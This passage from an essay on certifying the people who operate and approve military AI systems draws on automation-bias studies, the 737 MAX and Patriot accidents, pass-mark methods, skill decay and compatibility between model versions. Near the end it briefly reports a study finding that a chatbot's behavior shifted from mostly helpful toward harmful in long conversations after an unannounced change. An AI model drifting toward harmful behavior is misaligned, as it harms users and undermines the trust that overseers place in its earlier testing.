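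Better evidence that knowledge causes the difference comes from an experiment by Beggiato and Krems, described in Beggiato's doctoral thesis, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*. They gave three matched groups of 17 drivers different descriptions of the same cruise control. One description was correct, one left out the system's problems, and one added problems that never occurred. Each driver drove the same 56 kilometers of simulated highway three times over six weeks, with a visual side task. The researchers reasoned that a driver who expects trouble will leave that task alone.

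The correctly informed drivers cut back on the side task when a situation arose that the system might not handle. The drivers whose description left out the problems cut back only after they had met each problem once. A helicopter crew may not be able to learn this way, because it may not survive its first encounter with a problem.

The drivers who expected nonexistent problems gradually forgot about them, and were less watchful by the second drive. Drivers can also forget real limits. In a second study, 15 drivers read the manual and then drove a real car with cruise control ten times over two months. They tended to forget the limits they never ran into. A pilot who passes a test in spring and then flies only over open ground may have forgotten about the forest by autumn, so an old score will predict her decisions less well.

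### Teaching people more about an AI system

Kulesza and colleagues did an early experiment of this kind in 2012 with a program that recommended music. They explained to some users how the program worked, and those users formed more accurate mental models and were more satisfied with its recommendations. Satisfaction with a playlist is weak evidence of whether someone will notice a dangerous mistake, although researchers have for years cited the study as evidence that understanding helps.

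*From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, April 2026) found that a better understanding of a system can go with worse results. The researchers asked 48 people to write a job application letter with an AI assistant that suggested how to continue each sentence. Half watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant. The other half watched a nine-minute video that also explained how it generated and filtered its suggestions. The researchers planted a spelling or grammar error in two of every five suggestions.

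The second group correctly answered more questions about how the assistant worked, but their letters contained more errors per word. The difference was 0.67 standard deviations, which is moderately large. They also accepted more faulty suggestions per word and found the assistant easier to use. Rismani and colleagues suspect overtrust, in which people who feel they understand a system check it less.

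This result needs to be replicated before anyone bases policy on it. In the researchers' pilot study with eight people, the group that understood more accepted 11 percent of faulty suggestions, compared with 22 percent for the other group. In the main experiment, 42 percent of the group that understood more were native English speakers, compared with 67 percent of the other group. This difference matters because the outcome involved grammar. The researchers found no significant effect of native language on accepting faulty suggestions, but a sample of 48 people is too small to rule one out.

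Even if the effect is real, it isn't an argument against testing people on a system's limits, because the longer video explained how the assistant produced text, not where it would go wrong. The lesson for test writers is that operators with misplaced confidence in a system can score well on questions about how it works.

*Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025) used a more military task. Sixty people, most of them regular video game players, flew a simulated surveillance aircraft alongside an AI-controlled one and had to identify targets and their weapons. The AI's aircraft was harder to damage, so it made sense to send it near the weapons. Twenty participants first read a six-page description of their AI teammate, 20 flew a practice round with it, and 20 got only basic instructions.

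| Preparation | Quiz score (out of 3) | Average mission score |
|---|---|---|
| Six-page description | 1.85 | 1,287 |
| Practice round | 1.84 | 1,295 |
| Basic instructions | 1.50 | 1,275 |

None of these differences was statistically significant, although a three-question quiz was unlikely to detect a small one. The groups did use the AI differently. Both prepared groups were more likely to send it after the weapons, especially in the first two rounds, while the third group worked this out later. People who had read the description had learned something true about the AI but often applied it too cautiously. They gave the AI all of the dangerous work, which protected their own aircraft but usually lost them the bonus for finishing early.

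Among the prepared participants, those with experience of AI or machine learning scored lower on the quiz than those without it (1.45 against 2.11). Bowers and colleagues think the experienced participants may have brought expectations from other systems that didn't fit this one. A service that used a general AI test to choose operators for this system could have picked the wrong people.

### People who knew and relied anyway

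In 2016, weeks before the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, the company's president, Jon McNeill, tried the system. He wrote in an email that he had become so comfortable with it that he missed highway exits while absorbed in emails and calls, and that he knew this wasn't a recommended use. He would surely have passed a test on the recommended uses, even though he didn't follow them.

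*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a CSET report (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), uses Tesla to illustrate how users' misunderstandings lead to harm, and recommends qualification standards for user understanding. Its account supports changing the design at least as much. In the fatal crash it describes, Autopilot failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky, and the driver had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. US regulators later examined nearly 1,000 crashes and found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a part. They also concluded that Autopilot's design did too little to keep drivers engaged. In December 2023, Tesla recalled two million cars for a software update with more prominent alerts, and within months the regulators were investigating whether the update had worked.

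The case is an anecdote about one executive and a set of crashes, with no measure of what the other drivers knew. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) tested informed drivers more directly, in three test-track experiments with 106 drivers and a highly reliable but imperfect self-driving system. After 30 minutes without trouble, the vehicle in front changed lanes and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag. The researchers had explained the system's limits, and reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28 percent, with a Wilson interval of about 19 to 39 percent) hit the object while looking straight at it.

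### Two readings of the evidence

One reading of these findings is that people misuse a system mainly because they believe false things about it. If so, finding and correcting those beliefs should prevent much of the misuse. The experiment by Beggiato and Krems supports this reading most strongly, because the researchers told drivers different things about the same system. The AAA Foundation study is also consistent with this reading, especially since scores mattered only when the cruise control failed to respond.

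The other reading is that time pressure, design and incentives usually outweigh knowledge, so people who know the system's limits will still rely on it too much. McNeill's email and the test-track crashes fit this reading, and so to some extent does the cadet study, in which AI background predicted nothing.

Supporters of each reading can discount much of the other side's evidence. Someone who favors testing can say that the cadets answered questions about AI in general, and that the people with the writing assistant learned how it works but not what its faults are. A skeptic can say that drivers in a simulator have no appointment to miss and know that researchers are watching, so their knowledge is unusually likely to improve their decisions.

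The test-track crashes are the hardest to classify. The researchers had told the drivers about the car's limits, but they attribute the crashes to a mismatch in expectations. In their account, the drivers watched the object approach and didn't understand that they had to act. A driver can mark "the car may not detect a stationary object" as true and still, after half an hour without a mistake by the car, expect it to brake. If that happened here, these drivers would have passed a written test, but asking them halfway through the drive to predict what the car would do might have revealed the problem.

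On balance, the evidence indicates that knowing a particular system's limits helps people react when it reaches them, at least when they have time to act and have thought about those limits recently. There is much less evidence that general AI knowledge, or knowledge of how a system works inside, leads to better decisions.

### What a decisive study would look like

A study could distinguish the two interpretations by varying knowledge and time pressure independently. Half of the pilots, chosen at random, would take a course on the recognizer's limits, and the others would take an equally long course on something else. Each pilot would then fly some routes with ample time to search by eye and some with a tight deadline. The table shows invented results for the share of forest stretches where pilots rely on the recognizer alone.

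| What is true | Other course, ample time | Other course, tight deadline | Limits course, ample time | Limits course, tight deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False beliefs cause most over-reliance | 60% | 65% | 15% | 20% |
| Pressure causes most over-reliance | 25% | 75% | 20% | 70% |
| Knowledge helps only when there is time to use it | 60% | 75% | 15% | 70% |

In the third row, a test would be worth giving, but a high score would not protect against poor decisions on a rushed mission, so a commander would have to manage the deadline as well as the training. The same design could compare displays instead of deadlines, for example by turning the screen gray over forest for half the flights.

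The study should test serving operators on a system they use, which no study described here did. Each pilot should take a knowledge test and a prediction test before flying, so that researchers can see which test predicts the pilot's choices after allowing for flight hours and aptitude. Whoever grades the decisions shouldn't know the test scores. Pilots with low scores have to fly too, in a simulator, because a study limited to those who passed would make the tests look less predictive than they are. Commanders need a separate version of the study in which they choose routes and assign observers without using the recognizer themselves. Players in the surveillance game decided where to send the AI's aircraft, but they also flew their own alongside it.

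Such a study would also have to be larger than most of those above. It would need about 85 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.30, and about 350 to have the same chance of detecting the 0.15 that remained in the earlier example after allowing for flight hours. A squadron has fewer than 350 pilots, so several units with the same equipment would have to pool their results.

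## Certifying people for an intended use

Armed forces have to decide who may use a system long before anyone runs a decisive study. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons already requires the services to certify that operators have had training. For a certificate to prove more than attendance, someone has to decide what each person must know, how to test it and what score is enough.

### From the approved use to the certificate

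Certification starts with the intended use and the limits in the answer key. For each limit, the service works out what a pilot and a commander must know about it and what each must do when it matters. This includes deciding what people must still be able to do without the machine, which for the helicopter's recognizer clearly includes searching by eye. Reid (2026), in *What Must a Soldier Still Know?*, argues that commanders should make this decision for their own soldiers, then train and assess them against it.

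| Limit in the answer key | What the pilot must show | What the commander must show |
|---|---|---|
| It misses most vehicles over forest | Searches by eye when the display is empty (simulator) | Picks a route on which crews have another lookout (planning exercise) |
| Most alerts are false where vehicles are rare | Forecasts which alerts will be wrong (prediction test) | Assigns enough people to check the alerts (planning exercise) |
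| Nobody has tested it over snow | Knows that its performance there is unknown (question) | Declines a winter mission that depends on it (planning exercise) |

The certificate should state exactly what the person may do. A pilot's certificate might read: "May use version 3 of the recognizer to warn of armored vehicles, by day, below 300 meters, over open ground. May use it over forest only while a crew member searches by eye. Not assessed for snow or night." Her commander's would list the missions he may approve and the precautions he may not waive. A certificate that said only "qualified on the recognizer" would leave both free to use the recognizer in conditions nobody had tested.

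### Setting the cut score

The cut score, or pass mark, usually rests on expert judgment. The best-known method takes its name from William Angoff, an American psychologist who described it in 1971. A panel of judges who know the job first agree on what a borderline pilot is like, meaning one who only just deserves a certificate. Each judge then estimates, for every question, the chance that such a pilot would answer correctly. The cut score is

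*C* = (1/*J*) × Σ*ᵢ* Σ*ⱼ* *aᵢⱼ*

where *J* is the number of judges and *aᵢⱼ* is judge *j*'s estimate for question *i*. In other words, it is the score that the panel expects from a borderline pilot.

Suppose five judges rate a 20-question test, and the totals of their individual estimates are 14.2, 15.1, 15.8, 16.4 and 17.5. The average is 15.8, so the service sets the cut score at 16. But the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 14.2 to 17.4, and another panel of equally good judges could easily have set the score at 15 or 17. Many panels therefore discuss their estimates, look at how real candidates did on each question, and then estimate again. This usually brings the judges' estimates closer together, but the score they agree on may still be wrong.

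A more basic weakness is that judges tend to picture the pilots they know. If half the squadron wrongly believes that a warning light comes on when branches block the camera, a judge may reasonably estimate that a borderline pilot has a 50 percent chance of getting that question right. The estimate is accurate, but it lowers the cut score even though the misunderstanding could get a crew killed. The Angoff method is a way to estimate what a barely acceptable pilot knows, and the panel has to decide what is acceptable based on the mission.

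### How often the test gets it wrong

Even a perfectly chosen cut score will pass some people who should fail. If a person has the same chance *p* of answering each question correctly, the chance of getting at least 16 right out of 20 is

P(pass) = Σ*ₖ*₌₁₆²⁰ (20!/(*k*!(20 − *k*)!)) × *pᵏ*(1 − *p*)²⁰⁻*ᵏ*

Someone who knows 70 percent of the material, and so has a 70 percent chance of answering a randomly chosen question correctly, passes about 24 percent of the time. Someone who knows 90 percent fails about 4 percent of the time. The table shows how these rates change if the service raises the cut score or writes a longer test.

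| Test | Knows 70% and passes | Knows 90% and fails |
|---|---|---|
| 20 questions, cut score 16 | 24% | 4% |
| 20 questions, cut score 18 | 4% | 32% |
| 40 questions, cut score 32 | 11% | 2% |

Raising the cut score passes fewer unqualified people but fails more qualified ones, while doubling the number of questions reduces both errors. The five judges' disagreement over the cut score also matters, because the person who knows 70 percent of the material would pass 42 percent of the time with a cut score of 15 but only 11 percent of the time with a cut score of 17.

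Whether to raise the cut score depends on how much harm each kind of error does. In a group of 100 candidates, of whom 30 know 70 percent of the material and 70 know 90 percent, a cut score of 16 would certify about 7 of the weaker candidates and wrongly fail about 3 of the stronger ones. Raising it to 18 would keep out about 6 more weak candidates but fail about 20 more strong ones. The higher score is worthwhile if certifying a weak candidate does more than about three times as much harm as failing a strong one. That is probably true for a weapon but may not be for software that sorts photographs.

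Two common practices, allowing retakes and using multiple-choice questions, make these figures worse. If the weaker candidate can take three versions of the 20-question test with the cut score at 16, the chance of passing at least one rises from 24 to 56 percent. On questions with four options, a person who knows 60 percent of the material and guesses the rest gets 70 percent right on average.

### Questions that no total can excuse

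A pilot can score 19 out of 20 and still believe that an empty display over forest means the ground is clear. Some questions therefore have to be mandatory, meaning that a pilot who gets one wrong fails whatever her total score. A question should be mandatory if the service would not let someone who got it wrong fly with the recognizer the next day.

The list of mandatory questions has to be short, because good pilots misread questions. A pilot who knows everything but slips on 5 percent of questions will fail 19 percent of the time if four questions are mandatory and 40 percent of the time if ten are. An examiner can catch these slips by asking anyone who misses a mandatory question to explain the point aloud. A pilot who doesn't know the answer to a question with four options will still guess it correctly one time in four. For the most dangerous limits, a correct answer on paper should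 therefore count only if the pilot also does the right thing in the simulator.

### Type ratings and the 737 MAX

Civil aviation has long certified people for an intended use. In the United States, a pilot needs a type rating, a qualification for a particular model or family of aircraft, to command a large airplane or any jet. The applicant answers an examiner's questions about the airplane's systems and limits, then flies the airplane or a simulator through normal and emergency procedures. An applicant who fails any one area, such as handling an engine failure, fails the whole test, even after doing well in the others.

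A type rating is reliable only if the regulators who set its training requirements have accurate information about the aircraft, as Boeing's 737 MAX showed. Pilots who flew the previous 737 could move to the MAX after a short computer-based course, without simulator training. The new airplane had software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were close to stalling, and the pilots' manual did not explain it. Crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 killed 346 people after faulty sensor readings repeatedly activated MCAS. In a 2021 agreement with US prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the regulators who decided what training the MAX required.

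The crews held valid ratings, but their examinations could not test their knowledge of MCAS because the examiners and the manuals had left it out. This is the same problem as with the developer's answer key, except that a certificate also gives people false confidence. In their CSET report, Kahn and colleagues add that Boeing may have broken its own principle of designing for pilots' past training and experience. When US regulators let the MAX fly again in November 2020, they required simulator training first.

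Boeing had also assumed that pilots would recognize the malfunction and respond in time. The National Transportation Safety Board, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, found that the pilots' responses did not match the assumptions behind Boeing's hazard ratings. Sherry and Bashatah, in *The Need to Update Design and Certification Performance Standards for Operator Intervention*, trace the origin of one such assumption. Official guidance for flight tests allows a pilot one second to detect a malfunction and three to react, and the three seconds come from a document of July 1968, when pilots watched their autopilots closely. Unlike an airline pilot on a routine flight, a test pilot also expects a malfunction and knows which one is coming.

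Sherry and Bashatah propose that manufacturers prove, for each hazard, that operators can finish the necessary steps before the accident happens. They suggest that operators should run out of time in fewer than 0.1 percent of cases. Testing this with live crews would be impractical, since it would take about 3,000 runs without a failure to be 95 percent confident, so they propose computer simulation. Their method depends on how realistic the simulated operators are. But the principle is sound, and it limits what a certificate can do, because testing whether a particular pilot knows how to react is pointless if nobody could react in time.

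### Patriot crews before and after 2003

The US Army's Patriot batteries, which shoot down aircraft and missiles, are the closest military comparison. In semi-automatic mode, a person has to authorize each shot, but in automatic mode the system fires unless somebody stops it. In eleven engagements during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot units hit nine enemy missiles and shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen.

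The crews had certificates. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, draws on more than 35 years of work on these systems as a psychologist, and says that training before the war concentrated on getting crews certified to join the rotation. They qualified by carrying out set drills correctly. An Army board of inquiry later concluded that Patriot was too lethal for "crews trained to such a limited standard", as Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reports. (MANPRINT is the Army's program for fitting equipment to the people who use it.)

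Operational tests had repeatedly shown the Army that Patriot could mistake one kind of aircraft or missile for another, but Hawley found that this information was not included in operator training or battle procedures. Better questions would therefore not have been enough, because an examiner who took the answers from the training material could have marked "the system will not confuse an aircraft with a missile" as correct.

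The F/A-18 was shot down because a battery in automatic mode could fire once its launchers were made ready. After the Tornado was shot down, commanders had put their launchers on standby so that the batteries could stay in automatic mode without firing. Radar interference then produced a false missile track, and the tactical director, the officer controlling the batteries from battalion headquarters, ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare. One battery, still in automatic mode, fired. Hawley thinks the director either did not know this would happen or forgot in the heat of the moment.

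The director's situation would make an excellent simulation question: "Your batteries are in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, with launchers on standby. A missile track appears and you order the launchers to ready. What happens next?" If the director would have answered correctly at a desk, the problem was recall under pressure, which only a simulator could have exposed. The arrangement he was working under was also only a few days old, so no earlier certificate could have covered it.

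Afterward, the Army accepted that the system is sometimes wrong. It added more checks on decisions to fire, put incidents like those of 2003 into training, and taught operators to question how the system had identified a track. But in 2017 Hawley reported that training had not become much longer and that soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became truly proficient.

In a test of new Patriot software a few years after the war, the unit completed its training events, but individuals and crews did not meet their performance objectives, and simulated friendly-fire losses were still far too common. Army evaluators concluded that the new software demanded more of operators than the Army's training standard did. According to Hawley, the request to release the software nevertheless said that all was well and mostly ignored these problems.

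Hawley isn't neutral, since he warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992 and it didn't listen. But the board of inquiry and the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reached similar conclusions about training. His account ends in 2017, and the Army may certify crews differently now.

### What the Navy did differently

Like the Army's Patriot, the Navy's Aegis ship-defense system can track targets and fire by itself. Kahn and colleagues compare the two services to show how an organization can push its people toward or away from trusting a machine. The Army made automatic mode the default for Patriot and taught crews to react fast. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help identify a track, and they can do it by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. A Navy training manual warned that the equipment for telling friend from foe might well be malfunctioning.

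People who distrust a machine can ignore it when it is right. In 1988 the crew of the Aegis cruiser USS *Vincennes* mistakenly shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. The Aegis system had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian ships at the time, reported a military aircraft descending.

The comparison is good evidence that a certificate for "using an automated air defense system" could mean very different things in two services with nearly the same technology. It is weaker evidence that the Navy's approach is safer. The manual that Kahn and colleagues quote dates from 1991, so it can't show what the crew of the *Vincennes* had learned three years earlier. Patriot batteries also faced ballistic missiles, which leave little time for several people to confer. Two accidents in one service and one in the other are too few to tell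 us much about which has the lower error rate.

### Qualification standards and "meaningful human certification"

From these cases, Kahn and colleagues conclude that organizations and governments may need to create qualification and requalification regimes suited to each technology and its use. They contrast this with cars, where a software update may add automated features overnight and drivers get written notes but no test. The recommendation is sensible but brief. They do not say who would write the standards, what score would qualify someone, or how to tell a misunderstanding from a mistake made under stress, which seems to be what happened on the *Vincennes*.

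In 2019 Missy Cummings, an engineer and former Navy fighter pilot, argued that the long debate about "meaningful human control" of autonomous weapons should turn to "meaningful human certification". She was mainly concerned with certifying the weapon rather than the people who use it. People make many targeting errors, especially when tired or rushed, so having a person approve each shot does not guarantee a good outcome. She wanted the people who approve a weapon for use to establish through rigorous testing that it performs better than a human would.

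The proposals work best together. The people who certified Patriot were responsible for dealing with its tendency to misidentify aircraft, and operators needed to know about the fault for as long as it remained. If a service certifies only its operators, it may expect them to make up for a weapon that should never have passed. Cummings's approach of certifying the weapon has the opposite gap, because a commander may use the weapon somewhere other than the test range where it outperformed people.

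### Objections

Certification requires money and personnel. One member of the Patriot force, quoted in Defense.info's *Visiting the US Army's "Silent Service"*, said a well-trained crew takes four to six months to develop, and each battery needs at least three crews. But crews spend most of that time learning to fight, which the Army would have to pay for even without an examination. A knowledge test takes an hour. The expensive parts are the answer key and the simulator trials, which a service also needs for testing the equipment. A service can reserve the full procedure for uses in which an error could kill someone.

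The Pentagon's leaders worry more about delay. KJZZ quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as saying in January that the risks of moving too slowly with military AI "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". He could be right in some wars, because a recognizer that reaches crews six months late protects nobody in the meantime. But weak certification can also take a weapon out of use. After the second Patriot accident, the Air Force, which controlled the batteries' fire, stopped them from engaging anything without its specific permission, even in self-defense. Hawley says this in effect took Patriot out of the fight, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask permission. A service in a hurry could first issue a narrow certificate, for open ground by day, and widen it as results come in.

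The Patriot crews are also the best example of teaching to the test. They got very good at the drills, and their commanders took this for readiness. Hawley writes that errors like those of 2003 still appear in tests of Patriot upgrades, especially when events depart from the script and operators meet situations they haven't trained for. An examiner who wants to know whether a crew understands the system should therefore test the crew on cases that neither they nor their instructors have seen. Teaching to that sort of test would do little harm, since the only way to prepare is to learn how the system behaves.

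The objection about blame is harder to answer. After an accident, a signed certificate makes it easy to say that the operator knew the system's limits and ignored them. In 2003 the Army's board recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. He doubts that anyone can reliably supervise a nearly autonomous weapon through hours of boredom, and says he is no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for that job.

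A good certificate partly meets this objection by also recording what the service did. If investigators can see which limits the Army knew about, which of them it taught and how it tested them, they can tell whether an operator disregarded a known danger or had never heard of it. The service should also have to show, as Sherry and Bashatah propose, that a person could have acted in time. The crew facing the Tornado had less than ten seconds. In Sherry and Bashatah's analysis of ten rear-end car crashes, seven drivers could not have stopped whatever they did. A service could still blame the most junior person available, but that person would have some evidence to respond with.

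### What the law requires now

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules on this subject, but they do not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. Article 4 requires organizations that supply or use AI to do what they can to give their staff sufficient AI literacy. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' capacities and limitations and stay alert to automation bias. Under Article 26, organizations using such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but none of the three articles requires an examination.

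In November 2025, the European Commission proposed softening Article 4, so that governments and the Commission would encourage AI literacy and organizations would no longer have to ensure it. It also proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems, from August 2026 to December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and policing, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Anyone who has to comply should check the amended text. Even so, Article 26 is a useful model for armed forces because it makes the organization responsible for choosing competent overseers. Overseers also need authority. For example, a pilot who knows that the recognizer is failing needs permission to turn it off.

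Britain's Ministry of Defence published its own directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, in November 2024. It puts into practice ethical principles from 2022, one of which is that the relevant people must appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs. This is closer to requiring knowledge of a specific system than a general call for AI literacy is. But JSP 936 is policy for the whole department, so the team responsible for a particular recognizer would still have to work out what its pilots must know about forests.

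The U.S. defense bill for 2027 could turn some of the Pentagon's policy into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Senate committee's version would write the existing review of autonomous weapons into statute, require systems to let operators supervise and stop them, and create a repository of failures and near misses. It would also order a study of how AI affects the skills that soldiers need to retain. The House committee's version would mostly require the Pentagon to update its directive. Liang mentions no test of what operators or commanders know, but the existing review covers training, so putting it into law would at least make that part harder to drop.

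Congress was still negotiating the final text when Defense Daily published *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform*. If the final text omits the Senate's provisions, they may return next year. Senator Jack Reed, who co-wrote the bill they are largely based on, is in line to chair the Armed Services Committee from January, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

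A separate bill from Senator Adam Schiff, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, explicitly calls for adequate training and doctrine, reviewed quarterly, so that operators and "designated commanders" can understand a system's functioning, capabilities and limitations in realistic conditions. Apart from the quarterly interval, the wording closely follows the Pentagon's directive. A service could comply by having good training material available, whether or not anyone had learned it.

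Congress has been more specific about machines than about people. According to an overview by LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, the defense act for 2026 requires a standard framework for assessing the AI models the Pentagon uses.

### Whether the Pentagon could run such a program

The Government Accountability Office's October 2026 audit suggests that central help would be scarce. Besides the seven empty posts in the office that helps manage education on responsible AI, the auditors found that 29 of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's responsible AI plan were incomplete in April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). The council where the services share advice on responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Four parts of the department told the auditors that more collaboration could have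 eased problems they had during that period.

An older recommendation that the Pentagon has yet to carry out may matter more. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reports that the auditors want the department to put someone in charge of identifying its AI workforce, with a timeline. That workforce may consist mainly of specialists, not pilots whose aircraft carry a recognizer. But a department that has trouble counting its AI specialists will probably find it harder to list everyone who uses or approves an AI system, which it must do before it can certify them.

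It is unclear whether any armed force has published a test of what people must know about a named AI system. Services certify crews on particular automated weapons, as the Army did with Patriot, but they have a good reason to keep the questions secret, because an enemy could learn where to hide from a question about where a recognizer fails. They could still publish the method, including who has to take the test, how the judges set the cut score and how many people fail. Outsiders could then judge whether the certificate is good evidence that someone understands the system, without seeing the questions.

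### What a commander should have to show

Commanders make the larger decisions, but the Pentagon's directive requires certification only for operators. Schiff's bill would make a designated commander legally accountable for each engagement or class of engagements. It defines that person as the highest-ranking officer with operational or administrative authority over the system, who could be a general responsible for dozens of systems. Such an officer is unlikely to take a 40-question test on each system, and might learn little of use from it.

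A short planning exercise would suit the job better. The commander would receive the system's answer key and ten proposed missions, four of which go beyond what the tests support, and would have to approve, change or refuse each one. Refusing everything should also count as a failure, because the other six missions are sound. If passing requires catching all four bad missions, a commander with an 80 percent chance of spotting each one would pass that part 41 percent of the time, and a commander with a 95 percent chance would pass it 81 percent of the time. One of the missions should test whether the commander knows what an order will make the machine do, as with the order to bring the Patriot launchers to "ready".

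## Keeping a certificate valid when the system changes

A pilot's certificate can go out of date because she forgets the recognizer's limits or because a software update changes them. A refresher course helps with forgetting, but after an update, a refresher based on the old answer key would reinforce beliefs that are no longer true.

### How fast people forget

The broadest estimate comes from *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), which pooled 457 reports on skills that people had stopped using. People lost half of their training gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months, and half of their gains in speed after about 13 months.

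Suppose training raises a pilot's score on a simulator exercise from 60 to 90 percent, and the cut score is 80. If she loses half of that gain in 6.5 months at a steady rate, she drops below the cut score after a little over four months. With a yearly retest, she would fly for more than half the year with a score too low to pass.

Those figures are for skills that involve movement. Remembering that an empty display means little over forest is a cognitive task, and people may forget it faster. In *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998) combined 189 results on trained skills and knowledge and found greater losses on cognitive tasks than on physical ones. After more than a year without practice, performance had fallen by 1.4 standard deviations, which puts the average person below about 92 percent of people fresh from training.

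The rate also varies a lot by task. According to *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia*, skill in emergency airway management and defibrillation declines four to six months after training, but skill in inserting dialysis catheters lasts more than a year. *Long-term retention assessment after simulation-based-training of pediatric procedural skills* found that emergency doctors' performance of rare procedures on children was 15 percent lower six months after training. Performance then held steady for some years, but by four years it was no better than that of untrained doctors.

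These dates are less precise than they look. *Procedural Skills Decay in Emergency Medicine*, a review, found that most studies measured retention to judge a teaching method, and that most articles did not explain the timing of the retest. A study that retests people only at six months will report a loss at six months, even if they had lost most of the skill by week three.

None of this research concerns the limits of an AI system. The closest evidence is still the cruise control study, in which drivers forgot the limits they never encountered. It suggests that a service should retest rare limits most often. A pilot who flies over woods every week is regularly reminded about trees, but may go years without seeing mud on the camera lens.

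### How a better model can make a worse team

The idea that improving an AI system can make its users perform worse comes from Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*. They let people learn when to rely on an AI adviser, then replaced it with a more accurate one. The team's performance fell when the new adviser made mistakes where the old one had been reliable, but the team did better when it introduced no such mistakes. A shorter version of the paper, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), reports that performance stabilized after people had learned the first adviser's errors, dropped at the update and then stabilized again.

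Bansal and colleagues measure this with a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version gets right

Suppose testers run two versions of the recognizer on the same 120 scenes, each with a vehicle in it.

| | New version finds it | New version misses it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version finds it | 81 | 9 | 90 |
| Old version misses it | 21 | 9 | 30 |
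| Total | 102 | 18 | 120 |

Accuracy rises from 75 to 85 percent, but compatibility is 0.9, because the new version is right in only 81 of the 90 scenes that the old version got right. A pilot who knows the old version perfectly relies on it in those 90 scenes and searches by eye in the other 30, so she misses nothing. If she keeps doing this after the update, she will miss nine vehicles, even though the recognizer's own misses have fallen from 30 to 18. She will also waste time on 21 searches that she no longer needs to make.

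If the two versions' errors were unrelated, the new one would still find the vehicle in about 85 percent of the old one's successes, so a score of 0.9 is only slightly better than that. The score also doesn't show where the new errors are. If ten of the 90 scenes were over sand and all nine new misses happened there, compatibility is 0.1 over sand and 1.0 everywhere else. That update is dangerous, but its errors are much easier to teach and learn than nine misses scattered among scenes with nothing in common.

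### Language models that change between versions

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, measured the share of the old version's right answers that the new version gets wrong, which is 1 minus the compatibility score. In five updates of small open models, average accuracy rose by 4 to 20 points. Yet on one set of programming problems, each new version failed 17 to 40 of the 121 to 296 problems that the old version had solved.

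After an update, testers have to rerun the whole test set, including the cases that used to be safe, because no signal predicted the broken answers for every task and update. The old version's low confidence predicted them fairly well on a large set of multiple-choice questions, with AUCs of 0.74 to 0.84. On a set of programming problems, the AUCs were only 0.44 to 0.64, not much better than guessing overall.

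Newer commercial models vary widely in how many of the older version's correct judgments they preserve. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) had each version grade how relevant a passage is to a query, using the same instructions. Replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini turned 28.0 percent of judgments from correct to incorrect, and replacing Gemini 3.7 Flash with 3.8 did so for 2.3 percent. The paper describes these as shares of the old version's correct judgments, but they must be shares of all judgments, because the GPT model's accuracy fell by more than 20 points and losing 28 percent of its correct judgments would have lowered it by at most 17. On that reading, compatibility was about 0.5 for the GPT update and 0.95 for the Gemini one.

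The same GPT update raised accuracy slightly with a more detailed marking scheme. A staff officer's knowledge of a model may therefore remain accurate after an update for one way of using the model but not for another.

An operator may not know that the system has been updated. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) found in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84 percent in March 2023 to 51 percent in June. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a more recent study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. In long conversations, the balance of harmful to helpful behavior had reversed by the second test.

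### Thirty days

A January 9 strategy memo from the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, directs the department's AI office to arrange with vendors for "the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release" and makes this a primary criterion for buying models. The memo rules out working with models that are "months or years old" and lists testing and certification among the areas where the department must remove "blockers". It sets aside no time for users to learn what a new model gets wrong.

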